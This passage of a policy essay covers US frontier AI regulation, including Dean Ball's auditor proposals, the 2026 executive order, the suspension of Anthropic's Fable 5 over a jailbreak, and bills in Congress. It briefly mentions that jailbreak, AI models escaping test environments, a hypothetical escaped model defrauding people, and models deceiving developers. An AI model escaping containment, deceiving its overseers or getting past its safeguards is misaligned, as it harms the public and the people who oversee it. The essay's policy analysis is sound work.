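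Ball's stronger objection is that AI models are general-purpose. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, so its experts know which benefits and harms to compare. A frontier model may write a legal brief, teach a child and look for flaws in software. Ball expects a regulator of such models to have either a very narrow remit or authority over much of the economy, and he doubts that democratic politics would keep the remit narrow.

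Tegmark complained that America regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. Ball answered that inspectors check the restaurant that serves the sandwich and ignore the computers that helped deliver the ham. He would treat AI models much like those computers, as general-purpose technology that the law mostly deals with where people use it.

Opponents of approval also worry about delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a medicine, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. Officials also have an incentive to be slow, because they will be blamed if they approve something dangerous, while the people who would have benefited from an earlier approval usually never find out.

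The comparison with drug regulation favours Ball on measurement. Patients in a drug trial resemble those who will take the drug later, so the trial gives a fair estimate of the harm. Testers of an AI model cannot sample its future uses as reliably, and attackers will look for ways around its safeguards that the testers missed. But the comparison favours Tegmark on the burden of proof, because Kelsey could see that the evidence for thalidomide was inadequate without knowing what was wrong with the drug. Ball left some room for that kind of caution, saying he would be open to having labs give guarantees about empirical tests of their models, depending on the details.

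### Where Ball and the libertarians part

Ball agrees with libertarians about what can go wrong with agencies, but disagrees that government should leave catastrophic risk alone. He accepts that lawsuits cannot deal with the most extreme losses, so he wants someone to check the labs and would give much of that job to private auditors overseen by government. Many libertarians see no need for dedicated oversight of any kind.

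A dispute over testing in the spring of 2026 showed the difference. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, says that Trump officials had spent months dismissing AI's national-security risks, but some were now considering mandatory approval like the FDA's. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly made the comparison to the FDA, according to Tech Policy Press.

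In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argued that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would considerably harm innovation and competition. Ball discussed the plan the same day, May 8, with Rozenshtein and Frazier on a Lawfare podcast, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*. He and Frazier had already argued in Lawfare for giving the government time to "kick the tires" of new models before release.

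The draft order was close to what Ball and Frazier had suggested. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on May 21, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, the former AI czar, had called Trump that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that he passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead.

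The draft provided for a voluntary 90-day window before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Sacks and his allies still thought it went too far. Ball thought abandoning it would be worse, because the government would continue to get access to models through back channels, on terms nobody else could see, which he called "opaque and essentially lawless". Meanwhile, Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right were asking Trump for mandatory tests.

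### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, 2026. The most important change was to the time the government would have with a new model, which fell from 90 days to no more than 30. The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
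2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model to themselves. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month even if everyone followed the process.

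Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This limits only the powers officials can draw from that section, not any they have under other laws. The legal site Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new one. It expected the courts to stop any attempt that lacked plausible legal backing.

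Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order had no penalty for staying out, but that companies that did so might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

Safety advocates could object that the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model bad at hacking but good at deceiving its developers, or at designing biological viruses, would not qualify. Mandatory tests like those Mowshowitz has called for would have to cover much more. Still, the narrow benchmark is some evidence against Ball's prediction that politics would make any AI regulator broad, at least at first.

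### Fable and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, on June 12, the government issued a separate export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

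Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The law firm Steptoe adds that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw.

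The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no company can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so new releases would essentially stop if the government applied this standard to the whole industry.

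The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms access to both models returned on July 1, after 19 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic first agreed to security commitments. According to Steptoe, the company's commitments included looking for its own security flaws, reporting malicious use and coordinating future launches with the government. Commerce's AI lab also tested a new safety filter.

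On June 26, without waiting for a directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. Sobhan (2026) reported the request and Fable's return in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

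Ball explained why even short delays matter in a post on June 26, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. Labs recoup much of the enormous cost of training a model in the few months when it is among the best available. After that, competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Companies are also building data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and a list of 100 approved customers would not pay for them. For illustration, suppose the most profitable period lasts 120 days:

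| Delay | Days | Share of a 120-day period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from limited release to government approval | 12 | 10% |
| Fable 5, from suspension to return | 19 | 16% |
| Government access under the June order | Up to 30 | Up to 25% |
| Pre-release window in the May draft | 90 | 75% |

These shares are closer to upper limits than to estimates. If every lab has to wait equally long, the profitable period starts later but may be just as long. A lab can also finish its own tests while officials do theirs. A delay costs the most when it applies to only one company, or when foreign competitors keep releasing models in the meantime. Fable's suspension was particularly expensive because the model was already on sale and its rivals stayed available.

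### The unpublished framework

When the government suspended Fable, the review process Trump had ordered did not yet exist. Agencies had until August 1 to design it. On August 3 the White House said the agencies had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

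CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still secret on September 10. On September 29 the administration announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with the industry instead of regulating it. Two weeks later the August framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could share their models with other governments.

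Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. But they could publish the definition of a covered model, the kinds of tests they use and a company's right to appeal without revealing the test questions.

### What critics objected to

When Trump signed the order, Ball said it would create involuntary licensing in practice. In *What Should Be Done*, his June 26, 2026 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that events had proved him right and that literally nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He thought the administration itself did not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Steptoe reports that he had called the move against Anthropic "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was an attack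 on that company or an extreme form of concern for national security.

Ball joined OpenAI ten days after the post, so he had an interest in the matter. But people with no stake in the company reached much the same conclusion, including some who rarely agree with him. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It warns mainly of favouritism. Under secret rules, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while its competitor's went on sale. The worry that officials might punish a company they disliked had some basis, because the Pentagon had been trying since February to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

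Even so, the Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. It wants Congress to create a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. On the night it lost access to its own models, Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process established by statute.

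The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI, but its paper *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño 2026) concludes that the White House's improvised system may be worse than formal licensing. Londoño expects any vetting agency to suffer from industry influence and political interference. But an agency that Congress sets up has to give public reasons, tie its decisions to specific risks and allow appeals. Under the White House's system, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the complaint about the jailbreak had come from another private company. Londoño asks Congress for a statute that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do.

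In August, after the White House decided to keep its framework secret, Londoño's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* added that testing is supposed to reassure people that a model is safe, which secret tests with secret results can't do. It is also unclear whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model. Londoño thought a framework that raised so many questions was worse than none.

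### Whether licensing failed

The events of that summer were not a fair test of Tegmark's proposal. His system would include published standards, independent experts and a burden of proof that companies understood beforehand. Anthropic, by contrast, faced an export-control order based on evidence that officials had given only verbally, while the promised review process was still being designed. Tegmark could therefore argue that the episode shows what happens when a government without an FDA for AI suddenly decides it needs one.

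The reader who commented on Ball's essay had also predicted this. Lawmakers had not created a regulator, a frightening new capability appeared, and officials used the most readily available legal tool. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process the government would improvise under pressure and overreach. Trump signed the order a week later, but the process came too late to prevent this.

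Libertarians can answer that governments should be judged by how they actually behave, not by how an ideal agency would. The same administration would appoint the head of an AI agency, and officials who within ten days ignored the spirit of their own clause against licensing might also find ways around a statute. This objection is serious, but a statute would at least have given Anthropic a standard to cite and a clearer route to court.

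Ball's prediction that government powers would widen came true faster than he had expected, but in a different way. He had imagined unions and professions gradually capturing a state agency over ten or twenty years. Instead, federal security officials moved from voluntary access to a recall in ten days. There was no agency whose powers could widen, and groups like the teachers' unions played no visible part. Afterwards, Anthropic agreed to coordinate its future launches with the government, the kind of concession the James Madison Institute had feared.

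Publishing the standards would have dealt with several complaints. Companies would have known what they had to do, outsiders could have checked whether officials treated competitors equally, and a court could have compared a decision with the rule. Publication would not have removed the harm from delay. If Ball is right that officials do not know what would make a powerful model safe enough, it would not have helped much with the other complaints either, because officials would have had no standard to publish.

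Fable shows how hard it would be to write a safety rule for frontier AI. A rule that no jailbreak may exist would ban every model. Anthropic defended Fable on more practical grounds, arguing that it added little to the dangers of models people could already use. Testers can measure this by giving the same hacking tasks to the new model and its competitors. But if the law compared each model only with the last ones released, every model could be slightly more dangerous than those before it and still pass. A regulator would also need a fixed limit on hacking ability, and someone would have to decide where to set it.

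The episode is therefore better evidence against secret licensing than against licensing in general. It also partly supports the argument that officials know too little, because the government suspended Fable over abilities that Anthropic says other models already had. Yet in less than three weeks, Commerce's lab tested a new safety filter and the department let the model return. That suggests the government has people who can evaluate frontier models, even if it had not yet decided what they should look for.

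## Which rules each group would accept

The suspension of Fable gave even opponents of regulation a reason to want clear rules. Ball published the essay *What Should Be Done* with the Foundation for American Innovation while Fable was still offline. In it, he wrote that after the Biden administration used raw state power against the cryptocurrency industry in the early 2020s, even most of the industry's hardcore libertarians decided that predictable regulation would be better.

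Licensing every model is one way to make rules predictable, but Ball and the libertarian skeptics reject it. Liability, disclosure, private audits and rules for whole companies have wider support, partly because they can work without an official approving each release.

### Liability and very large losses

People injured by an AI system can often sue already under tort law, which lets victims of wrongful acts claim compensation for injury or loss from whoever was responsible. Libertarians like this system because courts deal with harm that has already happened, after hearing evidence from both sides. Companies that expect to pay for the damage they cause have a reason to prevent it, and they don't need anyone's permission to sell something new. Ball accepts much of this. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he writes that judge-made law adapts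 as harms appear, and that this is often better than having politicians legislate against hypothetical risks.

But he conceded to Tegmark that lawsuits fail when the damage exceeds what a company owns. The $100 trillion pandemic in his example would cost roughly what the whole world produces in a year.

The threat of a lawsuit is also too weak to prevent such a disaster. A company can't lose more than it has, so its expected cost is

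p × min(D, A)

where p is the chance of the disaster, D is the damage and A is what the company is worth. Suppose that a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of Ball's pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would save society an expected $50 billion a year. It would save a company worth $1 trillion only $500 million, so a company that cared about nothing except lawsuits would refuse to pay $2 billion for it. These figures are illustrative, but the gap exists whenever D is much larger than A.

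Ball also opposes making AI developers pay for ordinary crimes that their customers commit. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the criminal used a telephone, and he expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody sells spring water that gives the drinker human intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything anyone ever did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water for long.

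Ball also has practical objections. Lawyers tend to sue the richest defendant, who may not be the most at fault. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, however little it was to blame. Only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims.

This is somewhat hard to reconcile with what he told Tegmark seven months later, when he defended leaving most of AI to the courts. In the *Framework* he feared that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI standards, and that one bad ruling could disrupt the American industry. He probably had different cases in mind. He trusts courts to deal with businesses that use AI carelessly, and with a lab's own accidents. The *Framework* gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test environment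 and starts defrauding people online, and says OpenAI could and likely should be liable. That example was hypothetical in April 2025, but after the escapes of 2026 Ball's employer might face such a rule.

Safety advocates can support liability but don't think it is enough. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring labs to carry liability insurance. An insurer puts its own capital at risk, so it has a reason to inspect a lab before covering it. Insurance would help with large losses that the insurer could still pay. It would help much less with Ball's pandemic scenario, because the losses could bankrupt the insurer too.

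### Disclosure as common ground

In October 2024 Ball and Kokotajlo wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* for Time magazine. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to become, but both thought the public knew too little about what the labs were building. They wanted labs to announce when a model in development reached a major new capability, publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, and publish their case that a model is safe so that outsiders could criticise it. They also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers.

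Ball and Kokotajlo supported disclosure for different reasons. Ball favors it because lawmakers can require it without guessing what AI will become. Kokotajlo expects the most dangerous systems to be used first for AI research inside a lab, so he wants outsiders to hear about them before there is a product to inspect.

They later took part in what its presenter, Liv Boeree, called an "anti-debate" on whether government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. After some ordinary debate, each man had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own, and look for a synthesis. The question was awkward for them because the policy they had already agreed on, a disclosure law, fits neither answer. Under such a law, government forces companies to reveal information, but customers, investors and voters can decide how to respond.

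The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government had come to oppose state regulation of frontier AI. Ball thinks the similarity of the three laws is a reason to let states experiment, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

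California's SB 53 requires less public disclosure than the Time essay proposed, because what labs tell the state about internal models stays confidential. The public therefore learns least about these models, which are Kokotajlo's main worry.

Many safety advocates think disclosure is only a start. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the lack of any law requiring a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. It says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it. A libertarian could answer that the public knows about these retreats because the companies had published their commitments. But knowing about a retreat helps little if customers don't care and nobody else has the power to object.

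### Regulating the company

A disclosure law still has to specify whom it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating the company instead of the model. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing power. They expect frontier rules to cover perhaps five to ten firms in the United States.

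They think a threshold based on training computation will become a steadily worse guide to danger. In 2025 Ball estimated that algorithms were improving by about 400% a year. If labs need only a quarter as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after, so a fixed threshold would soon miss it. The threshold would also cover too much, because falling prices would let many ordinary companies train models above it.

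Even measuring the computation is difficult. Labs train models on data produced by other models, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computation used to produce that data, and whether to count failed training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case. A lab uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a small but powerful model. The small model falls below the threshold, though it would not exist without the large one. States could easily answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to design models that stayed just under the threshold.

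A law that regulates companies would avoid most of this. It could also cover practices that have little to do with any one model, such as whether a lab protects its algorithmic secrets and whether it would notice an employee sabotaging a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge while a lab is still training a model, and safety advocates share that concern. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a lab's internal use of AI matters more as AI does more of the research.

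However, a company with a small budget could reproduce a dangerous ability that a large lab had paid to discover, and the proposed law would not cover it. As a partial answer, Ball's *Framework* suggests that watching the frontier shows government what abilities many others will soon have. This early notice helps only if government uses it to prepare.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say what covered companies should have to do. A law could combine their trigger with a duty to publish a document or with much stricter rules, so a libertarian who liked the trigger's narrow reach might still dislike the law. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), written for the free-market blog Truth on the Market, Kristian Stout objects to general oversight of AI systems. He thinks the danger lies in particular abilities and in who can use them. He prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse,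 and would consider identity checks for customers who want the most sensitive features, similar to the checks banks do when someone opens an account.

Ball replies that punishing misuse leaves too much to the police. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, officers would have to pursue each case, while the developer might have no duty to make further frauds harder. Stout's customer checks would put some of that duty on the developer, so he and Ball may not disagree much about fraud. They disagree more about loss of control, where there may be no criminal customer to identify.

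### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private auditor that government charters and oversees. Ball called such groups "private governance bodies" when he proposed them in the *Framework*. He borrowed much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. His version works like this:

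1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses several private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer may choose one and apply for certification, or stay out.
3. The body audits the developer once a year. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
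4. The commission audits the private bodies from time to time and can revoke their licences.

The commission would include the heads of relevant agencies and people appointed by Congress and the president. Ball would not give it broad power to make rules, because he wants to keep it from expanding the way he predicted California's proposed regulator would. He would let the private bodies compete, since a body with needlessly expensive rules would lose clients.

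The liability shield is the main reward for joining, and it is a large concession because it could protect a certified lab after a catastrophe as well as after a minor fraud. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit it to accidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million of damage. Above that, courts could presume that the lab had been careful unless a victim proved otherwise, or the protection could disappear. Given his point about the pandemic, the shield changes little for the worst disasters, when victims would recover almost nothing anyway. It matters more for a loss of, say, $10 billion, which a large lab could pay.

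Some states have taken up the idea. LawAI reports that SB 813, a California bill with a liability shield, failed in 2026, and that Virginia has told a commission to study IVOs. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs. Certification there will help a company in court but won't protect it completely.

### "What Should Be Done"

By June 2026 Ball wanted to go further. About half of the 35 points in *What Should Be Done* cover the Fable episode, and the rest cover what should follow over the next six to 18 months. He would begin by turning the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. But he thinks a published safety plan is not enough, because outsiders can't tell whether a lab is following it and labs plan to use much of their computing power on automated AI research that the public never sees.

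So he wants auditors to check that labs keep to their own plans, and to examine how they govern AI that helps build better AI. He calls it "not a crazy view" that government should do this itself, but gives three reasons to prefer private bodies:

- They can pay technical experts far more than government can, and quickly buy the computing power they need.
- They are likelier to invent new ways of auditing, such as continuous checks that AI carries out.
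- Foreign governments may trust them more than an arm of the US government, which could spare American labs from separate inspections in places like the European Union.

Separate bodies could handle cyber risks, biological risks and recursive self-improvement. The national-security agencies would keep testing models and helping labs resist foreign hackers, but would not act as regulators. Government could then focus on jobs that only it can coordinate, such as getting software flaws fixed across critical infrastructure and building systems to detect new pathogens.

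Ball himself raises one of the best objections, that the auditors would only check labs against rules the labs had written. He accepts this for now because, he argues, nobody knows how to write an excellent safety standard for frontier AI, and the labs are best placed to write a decent one. After a few years inside the labs, auditors might learn enough to write common standards, or a government agency might write them. He says he is neutral between the two.

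This is weaker than the *Framework* in that a lab that promised little would pass an audit easily, whereas in the *Framework* the private bodies wrote the standards from the start. But Ball now contemplates making certification compulsory for the largest labs, which is tougher. If certification stayed voluntary, government could reward certified companies with legal protection or by buying only from them.

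OpenAI, which Ball was about to join, had expressed support for the general idea, as had Anthropic and Google. He is also affiliated with Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs and has drafted model legislation for them. But he had published the main design more than a year earlier.

### Whether auditors would be strict

LawAI notes that Ball likens his scheme to bank supervision. Bank examiners read a bank's internal records, question its managers and judge whether the whole institution is sound. They don't approve every loan, because loans change much faster than the law does. An auditor inside an AI lab could assess the lab in the same way, without holding up each model's release.

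But American bank examiners work for government agencies, while AI labs would choose and pay their auditors. Banking also shows the risk of letting companies choose. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and some lenders could switch to it from other agencies. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched in 2007, the year before it had to sell itself to Bank of America. The office also supervised Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

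Stout makes a similar comparison with credit-rating agencies, which earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. An auditor that gives a client a failing grade may lose it to a rival. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and losing one as a client could ruin an auditor, so the pressure to be lenient might be worse than in finance.

Ball anticipated the risk of lenient auditors. If two companies use the same auditor and one company's model causes a major disaster after a careless audit, the commission can revoke the auditor's licence, and both companies lose their legal protection. Careful companies therefore have a reason to avoid auditors known for leniency. Ball would also consider making auditors sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many auditors could come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off auditors' boards.

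The collective penalty is clever but probably too severe for the commission to impose reliably. If most of the leading labs used one auditor, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might be unwilling to do it. The penalty is also most likely to come after a disaster, too late to prevent the harms that worry safety advocates most. Having government assign auditors to labs instead would address the conflict of interest more directly, but it would remove much of the competition that Ball values.

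Another possibility is a self-regulatory organisation, in which the industry makes binding rules under government supervision. Lawfare reports that executive branch officials are considering one for AI. Every frontier developer would have to obey it, and could appeal its decisions to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. No lab could choose a more lenient auditor, though the labs might together capture the organisation.

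The Cato Institute discusses the same model, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, as its example. Cato now describes the risks of frontier AI, including loss of control, as "very much real" and says complexity is no excuse for inaction, but it still thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to judge those risks. This position is notable for a libertarian institution and close to Ball's.

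### Whether it is licensing by another name

Stout doubts that an IVO scheme would replace government. The auditors need a licence, access to private systems and a way to force labs to hand over information, and somebody has to be able to withdraw a certificate. He concludes that the scheme reorganises state oversight around new intermediaries. Concentrating oversight in a few of them could also slow the spread of defensive AI, which he considers the best protection against misuse.

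He is right about the machinery, but whether it amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a lab without a certificate. Under the *Framework*, the lab could keep operating under ordinary liability law. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball says certification could be a condition of working in the field, which would amount to licensing the company. He also expects large businesses would avoid an uncertified lab and insurers might refuse to cover it, so even a voluntary certificate could be hard to do without.

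Under Ball's company licence, a certified lab could release a new model without seeking approval, whereas Tegmark would require the lab to prove that each sufficiently powerful model was safe. Ball's scheme is therefore cheaper for labs but less reassuring to anyone who thinks a single release could be fatal.

### Who should replace the state laws

Preemption means a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Libertarians and AGI-aware conservatives both see the appeal of a single national rule. AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for the country, and small differences between state laws create legal work without making anyone safer.

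They disagree about what should replace the state laws. In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on new AI rules. In May 2025 the House passed a similar measure as part of Trump's budget bill, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. It would have suspended state rules without replacing them with a federal safety rule. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. A compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

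Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws, use some broadband funding as leverage, and draft a federal law that would override them. The order could not repeal any state law by itself.

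Ball blames some of the people behind this campaign for Washington's lack of preparation. He thinks they treated modest state transparency laws as a bigger danger than catastrophe, and he notes that an earlier draft of an order on AI, leaked in November, dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". He would replace the state transparency laws with a national version and add audits. He also thinks the worst problems with a patchwork of state rules come from other kinds of law, such as the Illinois restrictions on AI in mental health care.

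Safety advocates resist preemption because states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not. A weak federal law that overrode the state laws could leave the country less protected, and Congress might take years to return to the subject. They could raise this objection when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft proposed a three-year preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

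Ball considered the draft imperfect but very close to his own proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to loss of control but told reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

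### The bills in Congress

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the draft's frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong. In response to feedback, they had narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill itself addressed. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, which persuaded the advocacy group Public Knowledge to support the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

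The July bill turned much of Ball's scheme into legislation. The largest developers would have to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. A new under secretary of commerce would license the IVOs and have 180 days to write rules for them, and minimum requirements for safety frameworks would have a separate 180-day deadline (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Those requirements would have partly met the objection that labs were assessing their own work. The summary from Trahan's office also lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, which SB 53 does not, so the bill might have covered more of the escapes from test environments.

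Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two stronger proposals. None of the three had become law by December 4, 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

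| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Republican backer | None formally | None | Maloy |
| Who evaluates | IVOs | IVOs | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government standards before internal or public use |

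Of the three, the revised FRONTIER Act is the closest to what Ball wants. However, the power to block models goes beyond his June proposal, and the bill no longer offers labs one national rule. Libertarians who would accept a narrow statute in place of secret negotiations might also find the bill the least objectionable of the three. Obernolte is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version.

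The MONITOR Act relies on the kind of auditor Ball supports but adds the model licences he opposes. It would at least write into law the approvals that the Trump administration has been giving informally, which would address some of the complaints about the Fable episode.

The SAFE AI Act gives safety advocates the most. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it would go well beyond disclosure by setting standards that models must meet. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require people to oversee the work, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft is awkward for Ball, who signed the pacing letter but told 80,000 Hours that a government body overseeing the labs would be very dangerous. Hammond, who wants stricter oversight and specific safety standards, would probably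 accept it more easily.

Its main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about sixfold at the historical rate and about 17-fold at the 2025 rate.

The executive branch is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Labs may therefore have auditors before Congress decides who qualifies as one, or what should happen to a lab that fails an audit.

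## Whether competition with China rules out restraint

Any rule that might slow American labs raises worries about what Chinese labs would do in the meantime. Sacks passed on this worry when he called Trump on the morning of the cancelled signing in May. Tegmark told Ball in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* that China was the main reason people in Washington gave for not regulating AI.

"The race with China" covers two questions: whether the United States can risk slowing its own developers, and whether it should sell China the chips that developers need. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, addressed them separately at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), she promised to fight to rein in "unlimited development" of AI. She then said that, whatever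 people thought about regulation, she had not met one American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

### The race argument

The case against slowing American developers has four premises:

- China would keep going if America slowed down.
- America's lead is small enough to lose.
- Coming second would be dangerous.
- Rules cost speed.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If China would stop too, or if a particular rule caused almost no delay, the race would not be a reason to reject that rule.

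Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, made a typical version of this argument at the hearing. He said there would be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence, and that losing was not an option. But he was arguing for tighter control of American companies, and asked whether the country could trust them with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Someone who takes the race seriously can therefore want more regulation of some kinds, and many Republicans do want more regulation of chips.

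### How small the lead is

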